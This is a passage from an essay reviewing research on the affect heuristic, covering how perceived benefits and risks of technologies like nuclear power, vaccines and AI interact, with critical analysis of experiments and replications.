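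The difference in wording is a likely reason. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked about benefits to society, including jobs and money, and told people to leave out the risks. Skagerlund and colleagues asked for a personal opinion of how beneficial each activity was. A student who considers smoking pleasant but deadly could reasonably answer that it isn't beneficial, meaning it does more harm than good. Answers like this subtract the risk from the benefit, so they would produce a negative correlation between the two ratings even if nobody was confused about how dangerous smoking is. The two groups also differed in nationality, age and the scale they used, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

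### One activity, many people

The inverse relation is usually much weaker when researchers compare different people's views of a single activity. Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2016), in *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, asked British internet users about downloading files unlawfully. They measured only legal risk, using six questions about the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. Seven more questions covered benefits such as cost and flexibility.

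Across people, the perceived benefit and perceived risk of unlawful downloading had a correlation of −0.15 among the 658 asked about music and −0.20 among the 737 asked about e-books. So differences in perceived benefit account for only 2% to 4% of the variation in perceived risk. Imprecise questionnaires weaken the correlations, but the standard correction for this only strengthens them to about −0.20 and −0.26.

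Watson and colleagues call the effect fairly strong because they compare it with the correlations Finucane and colleagues reported for a wide range of hazards, which averaged −0.12 and ranged from +0.07 to −0.44. The effect is a little stronger than that average, but it is still weak, and anyone who quotes −0.85 as the strength of the affect heuristic should also mention figures like these.

Even this weak relation may not come from a feeling. People who often download music unlawfully have learned that it is convenient and that nobody has prosecuted them for it. They would rate the benefit high and the legal risk low, and both ratings would be accurate, since successful prosecutions are very rare. People who have never tried it might misjudge both. Watson and colleagues also found that people who saw more benefit reported more unlawful downloading two months later, but their ratings of legal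 risk did not predict how much they downloaded.

### Who shows the inverse relation

If the inverse relation comes from a quick feeling, people who stop and think should show less of it. Skagerlund and colleagues tested this with their 41 Linköping University students. They used each student's within-person correlation as a measure of reliance on the affect heuristic and compared it with scores on a set of mental tests.

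One of these was the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who did better on the test had a weaker inverse relation, with a correlation of 0.44 between their score and the index. The correlation for general intelligence was 0.47. Once the researchers controlled for intelligence, the correlation for cognitive reflection fell to 0.32 and those for arithmetic and numeracy disappeared.

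This evidence is weak because the study had only 41 people and cognitive reflection was one of several abilities the researchers tested. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.6. The researchers ask readers to interpret the result with caution.

Sleboda and Lagerkvist expected the same pattern in a far larger sample and found the opposite. They asked 3,228 Swedes to rate the harms and benefits of five technologies on scales from 1 to 11. The participants then filled in a questionnaire measuring *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. The researchers compared the 635 highest scorers with the 500 lowest. These are the across-person correlations between harm and benefit to humans:

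| Technology | People who enjoy thinking least | People who enjoy thinking most |
|---|---|---|
| Gene technology for plant breeding | +0.36 | −0.51 |
| Gene technology for stem cells | +0.44 | −0.50 |
| Pesticides | +0.42 | −0.39 |
| Food additives | +0.42 | −0.49 |
| Vaccination | +0.34 | −0.60 |

People who dislike thinking seem to believe that more useful technologies are more dangerous, as some theorists say they should, while people who enjoy thinking seem to make the error of taking usefulness as a sign of safety. That would be a strange result, and the pattern in the left-hand column probably has a simpler cause.

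The group that enjoyed thinking least rated nearly everything at about 7 out of 11. They gave pesticides 6.97 for benefit to humans, 7.39 for harm, and even 6.55 for benefit to the environment. If some members of this group tick numbers around 9 for every question and others tick numbers around 5, the first set of people will rate both harm and benefit higher than the second. The two ratings will then be positively correlated even if none of these people has an opinion about pesticides.

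The questionnaire on thinking would also tend to put such people in that group. It has 30 statements, and agreeing with 18 of them lowers a person's score for enjoying thinking. Someone who ticks "agree" for every statement scores 84, below the low group's cutoff of about 87.5. Participants were paid about two euros and reached these statements last, after 85 other questions. Skagerlund and colleagues removed 27 people with suspicious answer patterns, such as rating everything 1, but Sleboda and Lagerkvist describe no such check.

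Response habits can't explain the right-hand column, though. Giving similar ratings to every question pushes correlations upward, so without that habit the negative correlations among people who enjoy thinking would be, if anything, stronger. Sleboda and Lagerkvist suggest motivated reasoning, in which people use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. They cite Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found that people with better numerical skills were more divided over the risks of climate change and nuclear power. A kinder explanation is that people who enjoy thinking have learned more about these technologies and formed definite views. This group rated vaccination 8.69 for benefit and 4.35 for harm, which doesn't suggest irrationality.

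The two Swedish studies don't strictly contradict each other, because one compares each person's ratings of 64 activities and the other compares different people's views of one technology. Thoughtful people might be better at noticing that skydiving is both fun and dangerous, but still divide into supporters and opponents of pesticides. Neither study gives much reason to believe that thoughtful people don't show the inverse relation.

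How well people know a subject may matter more than how much they enjoy thinking. Sleboda and Lagerkvist cite a 2000 study of financial assets by Yoav Ganzach among those that found a positive relation between perceived risk and benefit. Ganzach found this for familiar assets, but people expected higher returns from unfamiliar assets when they considered them safer. Finance is a useful test because investors generally want a higher expected return before they will hold a riskier asset, which gives a standard to compare the answers with. No such standard exists for superintelligence, which is unfamiliar to everybody.

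### Ratings and probabilities

None of these ratings is an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Fox-Glassman and Weber note that cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet their participants gave nuclear power 64 for risk and motor vehicles 50. Participants also rated nuclear power highest of all 30 items for dread and among the highest for killing many people at once. Their risk ratings may therefore reflect how terrible an accident would be as well as how often accidents happen.

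Risk and benefit ratings don't share a unit either. In her review of the Hong Kong plan, Fox-Glassman pointed out that people might judge risks by lives lost and benefits by money. So someone who rates a technology 4 for risk and 6 for benefit doesn't necessarily think it is worth having.

Both problems are worse for catastrophic risk. Nothing on these lists could plausibly kill everyone, except perhaps through a technology's distant consequences, so participants never had to judge a danger of that size. If someone hears about cancer cures and lowers AI's risk rating from 6 to 5, their estimate of the chance of extinction might have fallen from 10% to 1%, or only to 9%, or they might never have had an estimate.

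## Experiments that change what people are told

Rating studies show that people who think nuclear power is useful tend to think it is safe, but they don't show that telling someone about its uses would make them think it is safer. To test that, researchers have to vary what they tell people about the benefits, say nothing about the risks, and see whether the risk ratings change.

Finucane and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with students at the University of Oregon. (Their paper gives the number of students as 213 in one place and 219 in another.) Each student rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives to American society on 10-point scales, then read a short text about each technology. The researchers randomly assigned each student texts that either praised the benefits, played down the benefits, stressed the risks or played down the risks.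 In the instructions, they told students that the technologies had another side, which the texts would leave out. The students then rated the risks and benefits of all three technologies again.

The text praising nuclear power is two short paragraphs long. It says that nuclear plants don't depend on shrinking supplies of fossil fuels or on oil from distant countries, can produce almost unlimited electricity, and will therefore help the economy grow. It contains nothing about accidents, radiation or waste, so a student who read it learned nothing about the chance of a meltdown.

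The text playing down the benefits is just as one-sided. Nuclear power supplies little of the country's electricity, it argues, and sun, wind and energy conservation could replace it. (The same industry produces "a substantial proportion" of American electricity in one text and "only a small percentage" in the other.)

The texts don't separate risk and benefit perfectly. The one praising nuclear power begins by saying that it has "many advantages over other methods", and a reader could assume that safety is one of them. But the texts separate the two well enough for a fair test. If people judge risk and benefit separately, a text about one should barely affect their judgment of the other.

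Information about risk also changed how people rated benefits. One group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, that federal inspectors worked at every plant and that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. Their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose almost as much, from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about the benefits of nuclear power.

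Three technologies and four kinds of text gave 12 results like this. For each one, Finucane and colleagues took the average change in the rating the text was about and the average change in the other rating. They divided each by its standard error, which measures how much an average is likely to vary by chance. Across the 12 pairs, the two changes had a correlation of −0.75. When one rating went up, the other usually went down. The only two exceptions were for the texts that played down the benefits of nuclear power and of food preservatives.

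### What individual students did

Individual responses varied a lot around these averages. Each student provided three before-and-after comparisons, for a total of 657. In 50% of these, the rating moved in the intended direction. For example, a student who had read about high risks gave a higher risk rating. In 33% the rating stayed the same, and in 16% it moved the wrong way.

When the text succeeded in changing students' rating on one question, their other rating moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. Predicted changes outnumbered opposite ones by about two to one, which is good evidence of a real effect. But the pattern is much weaker than a correlation of −0.75 suggests, because the other rating did not move as predicted in more than half of cases.

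Those were the cases most favorable to the theory, because they leave out every student the text failed to persuade. Across all 657 comparisons, the other rating moved as predicted in 34%, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and did not change in 44%.

### The replication

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment directly for two decades, although other researchers cited the paper more than 3,000 times. Efendic and colleagues, who knew of no earlier attempt, then ran it twice, with 776 Americans and 776 Britons. They used the original texts and preregistered both studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. They left out another British group that had read about both risks and benefits. Together the two samples were about seven times as large as the original one, and the participants were 39 years old on average, so the result does not depend on undergraduates' opinions.

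The correlation across the 12 results was −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the Britons, slightly stronger than in the original. The average changes in the rating that the text was *not* about are more informative. These are for both countries and all three technologies together, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| What the text did | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
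| Praised the benefits | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Played down the benefits | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| Stressed the risks | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Played down the risks | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

People infer that a technology is safer when they hear about its benefits. After reading about a technology's advantages and nothing about its dangers, they rated it 0.62 points less risky on average, a modest change of about 7% of the scale's range.

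The correlations of −0.87 and −0.84 don't show how large the effect is, because a correlation measures how consistently two things move together, not how far. Suppose every text moved the rating it was about by two points and the other rating by a tenth of a point in the opposite direction. The correlation would be a perfect −1.0, but the effect on the other rating would be too small to matter. Dividing each change by its standard error adds to the problem, because standard errors shrink as samples grow, so a tiny change can look impressive if enough people take part.

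Playing down the benefits did not raise perceived risk, so one of the four predictions was wrong. This failure is not visible in the correlation, which was still stronger than before.

Counting how many people moved in the predicted direction, as Finucane and colleagues did, has a different weakness. Somebody who lowers a rating from 9 to 2 counts the same as somebody who lowers it from 9 to 8. Efendic and colleagues instead used a mixed-effects model, which works with the size of every change. Roughly, it treats each one as a sum:

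change = effect of the text + tendency of the person + tendency of the technology + effect of the starting ratings + chance

The analysis includes a term for the person because each participant supplied three changes, and someone who moves a long way on nuclear power may well do the same on natural gas. Treating the 4,656 changes as if each came from a different person would make the results look more certain than they are. The starting ratings matter because someone who has already given a technology a 1 for risk can't go any lower. The term for the technology is meant to extend the result to other hazards, but it can't help much with only three technologies.

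### Which texts carry over most

The four changes in the table are hard to interpret separately because no group rated everything twice without reading anything in between. Ratings might drift when people give them a second time. If risk ratings tend to fall a little without any reading, part of the 0.62 is drift, and playing down the benefits may have raised perceived risk slightly while the drift hid the increase.

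Comparing groups that read opposite texts avoids this problem, since any drift should affect both groups equally. Changes in risk ratings differed by 0.48 points between people who read praise for the benefits and people who read criticism of them. Changes in benefit ratings differed by 1.75 points, more than three times as much, between people who read that the risks were high and people who read that they were low.

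The texts about risk were slightly more persuasive on their own subject, but that explains only a small part of the difference. By the model's estimates, opposite texts about risk moved risk ratings about 2.8 points apart and benefit ratings 1.75 points apart, or about six-tenths as far. Opposite texts about benefits moved benefit ratings about 2.3 points apart and risk ratings only about a fifth as far. News about danger seems to change how useful people think a technology is far more than news about usefulness changes how dangerous they think it is.

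The promise of cures from AI is information about its benefits. If it affects people the way the texts about nuclear power did, it should make them think AI is a little safer, but the replication gives no reason to expect it to cancel a strong fear.

### New products

Nuclear power had been in the news for decades when the Oregon students read about it, so most of them must already have had feelings about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Early Judgments of Product Innovations* (King and Slovic, 2014) tested whether the same thing happens with products that people have never seen. In the study, 150 people saw three innovations, called Power Mat, Vaccine Strips and Simple GPS, and rated them on 11-point scales, judging the products for themselves rather than for society as a whole. After half an hour of unrelated tasks, they saw each product again with a text about only its risks or only its benefits,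 and gave new ratings.

The pattern was stronger than in Oregon, with a correlation of −0.87 across the 12 results. The text worked as intended in 59% of cases, and in those cases the other rating moved as predicted 62% of the time and in the opposite direction 17%. Perhaps people rely more on a general impression when they have little other information, but the products, the texts and the interval between ratings all differed from the original study, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

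Two of the 12 results were contrary to expectation, and both involved texts about benefits. After reading praise for the Power Mat, people did not rate it significantly more beneficial, but they rated it significantly riskier. After reading criticism of the usefulness of Vaccine Strips, they rated the benefit about the same and the risk significantly lower. King and Slovic count both results as support for the affect heuristic, because the benefit ratings had also shifted slightly in the unexpected direction, opposite to the risk ratings. That interpretation is generous, since a benefit rating that hardly changed is a poor explanation for a large change in the risk rating. Something else about the texts or the half-hour wait may have been responsible.

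In a smaller experiment with 42 people, King and Slovic gave no information about risks or benefits. They told some participants that most people in an earlier study had liked three new products (a tricycle, a dog bowl and a fruit bowl), told others that most people had disliked them, and told the rest nothing. People who heard that others liked the products rated the benefits 4.4 points above the risks, about the same as the 4.0 points among people who heard nothing. People who heard that others disliked the products rated the benefits 0.7 points below the risks.

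The difference is large, but it doesn't necessarily reflect a mistake. If most people who have looked at a tricycle dislike it, it may have a flaw, such as a tendency to tip over.

### Hurrying people

Finucane and colleagues also tried to change how people judged instead of what they knew. They expected the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit to be stronger when people had little time to think. They asked 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. Half took as long as they liked. The others watched an on-screen clock run from green to red in 5.2 seconds, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

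The average within-person correlation was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others. Both figures leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings strongly affected the results. If hurrying had no effect, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would still turn up about one time in twenty (p = 0.05, one-tailed). On the more usual two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, the p-value is about 0.11, and most psychologists would not regard that as a finding.

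Comparing different students' views of the same item gave a clearer result. The correlations across students averaged −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it, and 19 of the 23 items moved in the predicted direction. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation went from +0.07 to −0.71. But each group had fewer than 30 students, so each item's correlation is very imprecise, and the items are not independent tests because the same students rated them all.

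The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per rating and the unhurried ones about 5.5. That is too little time to work out the risks of a chemical plant, so the experiment compared quick answers with slightly quicker ones rather than analysis with feeling. One could argue that finding any difference is therefore impressive, or that such a small change in speed is unlikely to have caused it.

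A direct replication would help settle this, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest is an experiment by King and Slovic, who asked some people to keep a nine-digit number in their heads while they judged new products. Memorizing a number should have left less room for thought, as time pressure does. But the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was almost the same with the number (−0.43) as without it (−0.42). King and Slovic suggest that people were already relying on their feelings, so taking away some of their attention changed nothing. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, having expected the people memorizing numbers to rely more on their feelings.

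A third group in the same experiment listed each product's risks and benefits and ranked them before giving any ratings. (The paper reports 150 participants for this experiment too, though its statistics imply nearer 250.) The correlation in this group was only −0.22, about half as strong. So getting people to think more carefully weakened the inverse relation, although interfering with their thinking did not strengthen it.

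*Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* provides indirect evidence on whether people rely more on their feelings when hurried. The affect gap is the difference between how people choose when the possible outcomes arouse strong feelings and how they choose when the outcomes don't. If hurried people rely more on their feelings, time pressure should widen the gap. It stayed about the same, and even narrowed slightly on measures of decision quality and risk aversion. The experiment tested choices rather than ratings of hazards, so it wasn't a replication of the Australian study. But the claim that time pressure makes people rely more on their feelings now rests mainly on that study's 54 students, and is much less well supported than the finding that a text about benefits can change perceived risk.

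### Experiments with vaccines

Most of the newer experiments that vary a benefit and measure perceived risk are about vaccines. They are more realistic than the Oregon texts in one respect, because people who read about a vaccine's benefits usually read about its side effects too.

In *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions* (2023), Felgendreff, Renkewitz and Betsch invented a disease called dysomeria and a vaccine against it. Their American participants saw a table showing how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people caught the disease after exposure, and how often the vaccine caused fever, headache and a rash. Some participants read about a vaccine that prevented 20% of infections, while others read about one that prevented 81% or 100%. The researchers separately varied the side effects, so that fever followed vaccination in about 17% or 34%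 of cases. They then asked participants to rate the vaccination's risk from 0 to 100.

People thought the vaccine was less risky when it worked better, even though they were also shown the rates of side effects. In the first experiment, about 320 people saw an effectiveness figure and passed a test of whether they understood the table. Effectiveness explained about 8% of the variation in their perceived risk, while side effects explained about 1%, although the question was presumably about side effects. In a second experiment, with 541 people, the figures were 5% and 1%.

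The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because going from 20% to 81% effectiveness is a larger change than doubling the rate of fever. A person might also reasonably think that being vaccinated is risky if the vaccine barely works, since they could still catch dysomeria. The disease's rarity weakens this reason, as the instructions gave a rate of one case per 100,000 people a year. But the table gave the risks only for people exposed to the virus, and some readers may have overlooked the difference. Even so, people who understood the table should have given more weight to a doubling of the side effects.

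Results for real vaccines are more mixed. *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* (Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Germany in April 2021, after reports of rare blood clots had frightened many Germans away from the AstraZeneca vaccine. Some participants saw a chart comparing, for each age group, the number of intensive-care admissions the vaccine would prevent with the number of blood clots it would cause. They rated the vaccine's risk at 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.18 among people who didn't see the chart.

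The chart included the actual rate of clots, so the lower rating could be a response to the risk information. To test whether the benefits mattered, the researchers made two versions, one with an infection rate ten times as high. In that version, the vaccine prevented far more admissions but caused the same number of clots. Perceived risk was nearly the same for both, at 3.56 and 3.70, so the much larger benefit did not make the vaccine seem noticeably safer.

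A month later, they repeated the experiment and also asked participants how likely they thought they were to get blood clots from the vaccine. The chart again led people to rate the vaccine as less risky, but it hardly changed how likely they thought clots were. Those answers averaged 3.81 with the chart and 3.87 without it on a 7-point scale.

This makes it harder to apply the earlier experiments to AI. Finucane, Efendic and King and their colleagues all asked people how risky something was, not how likely a specific disaster was. The vaccine experiment shows that one of these measures can fall without the other. It can't show that this usually happens, because it is a single experiment and its chart covered both risks and benefits.

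Two other experiments raised the perceived benefit of a vaccine without lowering its perceived risk. In *Explaining the Mechanism Behind mRNA Vaccines Influences Perceived Vaccine Effectiveness*, Felgendreff, Rebitschek and colleagues (2024) gave people a text about how mRNA vaccines work, in addition to figures on risks and benefits. Readers of the text thought the vaccine was slightly more effective but no less risky. *Explaining seasonality increases perceived effectiveness of influenza vaccination* had the same result with an additional text about the flu.

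These results are consistent with the Efendic replication. If about a fifth of a change in perceived benefit carries over to perceived risk, a slight improvement in perceived effectiveness should lower perceived risk by too little for most studies to detect. The results also suggest that mildly good news about a technology does very little to make people feel safe.

### Warnings that lower perceived benefits

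The texts that stressed risk produced the largest of the four changes in the replication. People lowered their ratings of the *benefits* by a full point after reading about radioactive waste, Chernobyl and plutonium, and about comparable problems with gas and preservatives. But nothing in the texts implied that a nuclear plant produces less electricity than readers had thought.

The experiments therefore give decent support, at least for these three technologies, to Marc Andreessen's complaint that fear of a technology makes people overlook what it is good for. They give less support to the criticism that people like him make others feel safe by promising cures. If fear has the same effect with AI, someone who has just read that AI could kill everyone will be too pessimistic about whether it can help design a drug. Those who warn about AI should care about this, because anyone weighing a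 delay needs a fair estimate of what would be lost by it.

Some of the change may be reasonable. Participants were asked how beneficial the use of the technology was in general (the American version added "to U.S. society as a whole"). Someone who has just learned that nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years could sensibly answer that nuclear power does less good than they had thought. The question about risk leaves less room for weighing harms against benefits, which might partly explain why benefit ratings moved further than risk ratings.

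Reassuring information also has this effect. People who read that the risks were low raised their benefit ratings by 0.74 points. An AI company that publishes good safety results might therefore convince some people that its product is more useful, even if the product hasn't changed.

### Disputing the benefits

The affect heuristic predicts that criticizing a technology's usefulness will make it seem more dangerous, just as praising it will make it seem safer. Of the heuristic's predictions, the one about criticism has done worst in experiments. It failed for two of the three technologies in the Oregon study. In the replication it failed on average across all three, although the texts did persuade people that the benefits were smaller. In King and Slovic's study it failed in one of three cases, the Vaccine Strips.

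The dysomeria experiment suggests the same thing, and unlike the other experiments, it included a group who saw a table that left out the vaccine's effectiveness. This group and people who read that the vaccine prevented only 20% of infections thought it was about equally risky, but reading that it worked well lowered perceived risk. This is only one comparison, and the vaccine was imaginary, but drift between two ratings can't explain the result because each participant rated the risk only once.

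Efendic and colleagues offer two possible reasons why people who hear that a technology is not much use may not conclude that it is riskier. One is that reading about few benefits may not arouse much feeling, whereas reading about danger does. The text on natural gas, for instance, explains that gas can't power lamps or refrigerators, which seems unlikely to upset anyone. The other is that people may know that society seldom tolerates things that are both useless and dangerous.

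There is also a more ordinary explanation. The text playing down nuclear power describes an industry that supplies little electricity and that other sources may replace, so a reader could expect fewer reactors and therefore less risk to the country. That inference would lower the risk rating while a worse overall impression raised it, and the two effects might roughly cancel. This explanation would work less well for food preservatives.

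Critics of AI companies probably won't make people more worried about catastrophe by disputing the promised cures. If the physician Emilia Javorsky convinces her listeners that superintelligence won't cure cancer, and they respond like the participants in the replication, they will expect less from AI but think it about as dangerous as before. This is the right response for someone who had never let the promise of a cure affect their estimate of the danger.

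Suppose someone hears that AI will cure cancer and, for no better reason, starts to think it safer. If he then hears a persuasive argument that it won't, he should return to his original estimate of the danger. These experiments give little reason to think he will, but they don't settle the question, because their participants read only praise or only criticism. To test it, an experiment would need to have people read the promise and then the rebuttal, and rate the danger after each.

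## Tests of the competing explanations

People who read about a technology's benefits tend to rate it as less risky, but this doesn't show that a good feeling connects their ratings of benefit and risk. Finucane and colleagues asked Oregon students about risk and benefit, not about how much they liked nuclear power. Efendic and colleagues, who did the same in their replication, warn that they can't identify the mechanism from their results and that people may infer risk from benefit by reasoning alone.

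One of their analyses doesn't test the mechanism, because it compares two ratings and neither measures how much people liked the technology. The more people changed their rating of the quality the text described, the more they tended to change the other rating. That would happen if they reasoned directly from usefulness to safety, but also if liking a technology affected both ratings.

If feelings link people's judgments of AI's benefits and risks, a promise that AI will cure diseases should reassure almost anyone who likes the promise. If the effect instead comes from what people mean by "risky", the promise may not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

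### Feelings

The affect heuristic holds that people judge risk by their feelings. If this is right, researchers should be able to change how risky a technology seems by changing people's feelings, without telling them anything about the technology.

In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) showed some people photographs of houses in a flooded region, and those people then thought the risk of flooding was greater. The photographs presumably frightened people, but they also reminded them of floods, and Keller and colleagues acknowledge that fear and ease of recall are closely related. We also can't learn anything about benefits from their experiment, since floods have hardly any.

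An older experiment avoids the first problem. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983), in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, had people read a short news report of a tragic death and then estimate how many people die of various causes. The report raised the estimates for all the causes, even those unrelated to the death in the story, and a report of a happy event lowered them. A story about a murder shouldn't make it easier to remember cases of leukemia, so the feeling the story produced is the more likely explanation. But Johnson and Tversky didn't ask about benefits either.

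The evidence that feelings strengthen the relation between risk and benefit is much weaker. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed hundreds of Swedish tourists, Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic surveyed 733 Swedes about their feelings and about the risks and benefits of everyday activities (*The affect heuristic, mortality salience, and risk*, 2014). Worse feelings went along with higher perceived risk and stronger correlations between risk and benefit. Efendic and colleagues cite this as research that manipulated mood, but it was a survey, so people who felt worse may also have differed in other ways.

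The same team had run an experiment soon after the disaster, reported in *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster* (2008). Swedish undergraduates who were reminded of the tsunami saw more risk in the world than those who were not. The team also varied how easily thoughts about the tsunami came to mind, and this changed the answers too. The result therefore supports both explanations, feelings and ease of recall, about equally.

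In the replication of the Oregon experiment, the 776 American participants used sliders to report how pleasant and how energetic they felt at that moment. Among people in a more pleasant mood, a change in either the risk or the benefit rating went along with a larger opposite change in the other. The estimated strength of this link was −0.70 for someone in an average mood and −0.79, about an eighth stronger, for someone one step more cheerful (probably one standard deviation).

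The p-value for the difference was 0.025, but this was one of three tests, and a common correction for running three would require a p-value below about 0.017. The other two tests found no effect of energy, either alone or in combination with pleasantness. The affect heuristic also didn't clearly predict the result. Efendic and colleagues had listed several possibilities, including that a good mood would weaken the link by making it harder to respond to bad news. The Swedish survey seems to show the opposite pattern, since distress over a disaster went with stronger correlations there. The two studies may not conflict, because few of the Americans were in a bad mood, but neither study assigned moods to participants.

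*Fear, Anger, and Risk* (Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, 2001) raises a deeper problem for the idea of one good-or-bad feeling. It found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and angry people judged them optimistically, although both emotions are unpleasant. If that holds for AI, someone furious about data centers and electricity bills might think extinction less likely than someone who is frightened.

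Feelings can also follow from judgments. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a study of climate change, questions the usual assumption that feelings drive perceived risk and not the reverse. The explanation that best fit its data from British adults was that each influences the other. So even if people who feel better about AI after hearing of cures also think it is safer, that wouldn't be enough to show that the feeling caused the judgment.

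### Ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. This could produce the inverse relation even if feelings played no part. A text about nuclear power's contribution to the economy makes a reader think of factories and electric light. Those examples are still on his mind when he judges the risk, so he thinks of fewer accidents and rates the risk lower.

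Recall would explain why playing down the benefits didn't raise perceived risk in the replication. A text saying that nuclear power supplies little electricity may lower the reader's opinion of it, but it doesn't bring accidents to mind. Recall less easily explains why the texts that played down the risks raised perceived benefit, since reading about reactor inspections seems unlikely to remind anyone of cheap electricity.

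Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, directly compared recall and feelings as explanations for risk judgments. In the experiment, 143 Americans considered 11 causes of death, such as homicide and stomach cancer. For each cause, they had to write down either two or eight people in their social circle who had died of it. Half the time, they also saw a disturbing image, such as a photograph of a cancerous stomach lining. They said how the risk made them feel, estimated how many Americans die of it each year, and said how much public money should go toward saving one person from it.

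The median estimate was 30,000 a year when the instructions called for eight deaths and 25,000 when they called for two (p = 0.02). The median amount of money rose from $40,000 to $50,000 (p = 0.04). The images had no detectable effect on either answer, so the results appear to favor the recall explanation.

Efendić concedes, though, that the experiment may simply have manipulated recall more successfully than feelings. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the images lowered the average feeling only from 18.5 to 17.4. People already feel terrible about stomach cancer, so a photograph can't make them feel much worse.

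It isn't clear that the experiment manipulated recall either. In 63% of cases, participants couldn't name anyone. Asking for eight victims of Parkinson's disease also suggests that most people could name several, and participants might reasonably raise their estimates for that reason. Efendić partly intended this hint. But the instruction made no detectable difference when people couldn't think of anyone, and the effect of a hint alone should have been easiest to see in those cases.

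A further analysis suggests that the two explanations may be parts of one process, in which remembering more deaths makes people feel worse and feeling worse raises their estimates. The estimated effect of this chain is only barely distinguishable from zero. Participants did not rate benefits, so the experiment shows at most how people judge risk, not why they judge useful things to be safe.

*How do people judge risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) compared the two shortcuts without manipulating either. Overall, the number of cases in people's social circles best fitted their answers, and what they had seen in the media made almost no difference. But feelings mattered relatively more when people rated "perceived risk" than when they judged how often people die of something. The evidence for the inverse relation consists mostly of such risk ratings, so it may exaggerate how much feelings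 affect people's beliefs about how often things go wrong.

### Trust in the people in charge

Very few people can inspect a reactor or a language model, so a reasonable substitute is to ask whether the people running it are competent and honest. Someone who trusts them will tend to believe their claims that it is useful and safe, while someone who distrusts them will doubt both claims. Ratings of benefit and risk would then move in opposite directions across people because both depend on trust.

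In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) proposed that people trust those who share their values, and that this trust raises perceived benefit and lowers perceived risk. If so, the relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit should be weaker among people with the same level of trust. They surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener, and found that the relation weakened when they controlled for trust.

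How much it diminishes depends on how closely trust is related to each rating. Statisticians calculate the remaining correlation like this, where r is a correlation and R, B and T stand for risk, benefit and trust:

(r_RB − r_RT × r_BT) / √((1 − r_RT²) × (1 − r_BT²))

Suppose risk and benefit correlate at −0.40, and trust correlates at −0.50 with risk and +0.50 with benefit. Controlling for trust changes the correlation between risk and benefit to (−0.40 + 0.25)/0.75 = −0.20, so trust accounts for half the relation.

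The best recent figures for trust are far lower. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands about 33 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons. Confidence in the authorities that regulate a hazard had a standardized coefficient of −0.16 for perceived risk and +0.16 for perceived benefit. With those numbers, the formula reduces the −0.40 only to about −0.38.

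This calculation is rough. The coefficients aren't simple correlations, because they come from a model that also allows for knowledge and for differences between hazards and between people. Single questions also measure trust imprecisely, and trust in regulators may matter less than trust in companies. Still, trust would have to be several times as influential as Pauer and colleagues found to explain most of the inverse relation.

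*Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000) reported from 91 people that trust matters when people know little about a hazard and doesn't when they know a lot, but a much larger replication did not find this. The original result would have made trust especially important for superintelligence. In the replication, trust was very slightly *more* closely related to perceived risk among people who felt knowledgeable (−0.18) than among those who didn't (−0.15). In an unplanned analysis, trust also mattered a little more to people who felt they lacked personal control over a hazard. That might apply to AI, but the difference was just as small.

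People may also trust an industry because they already like what it makes. In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) compared this explanation with the reverse, that trust leads people to accept a product, using three sets of data on British attitudes to genetically modified food. They concluded that trust reflected how acceptable people found the food rather than causing them to accept it. A general evaluation of the food accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust had in common. If they are right, controlling for trust removes part of the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit because trust reflects how much people like the product.

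Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, accepts that most of this research uses surveys, which provide little evidence about cause, and calls for more experiments. The Oregon texts don't provide that experimental evidence. The text playing down the risks of nuclear power mentions federal inspectors, which might well increase trust, but the text praising its benefits doesn't mention who runs the plants.

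### Making beliefs fit a verdict

People find it uncomfortable to think that something is right but will turn out badly. One way to relieve this discomfort is to adjust their beliefs until they all support the same verdict. Dan Simon and colleagues have studied this with imaginary legal cases. People who settle on a verdict also come to think that the separate pieces of evidence support it more strongly than they first thought, so a mixed case seems clear even though the evidence hasn't changed.

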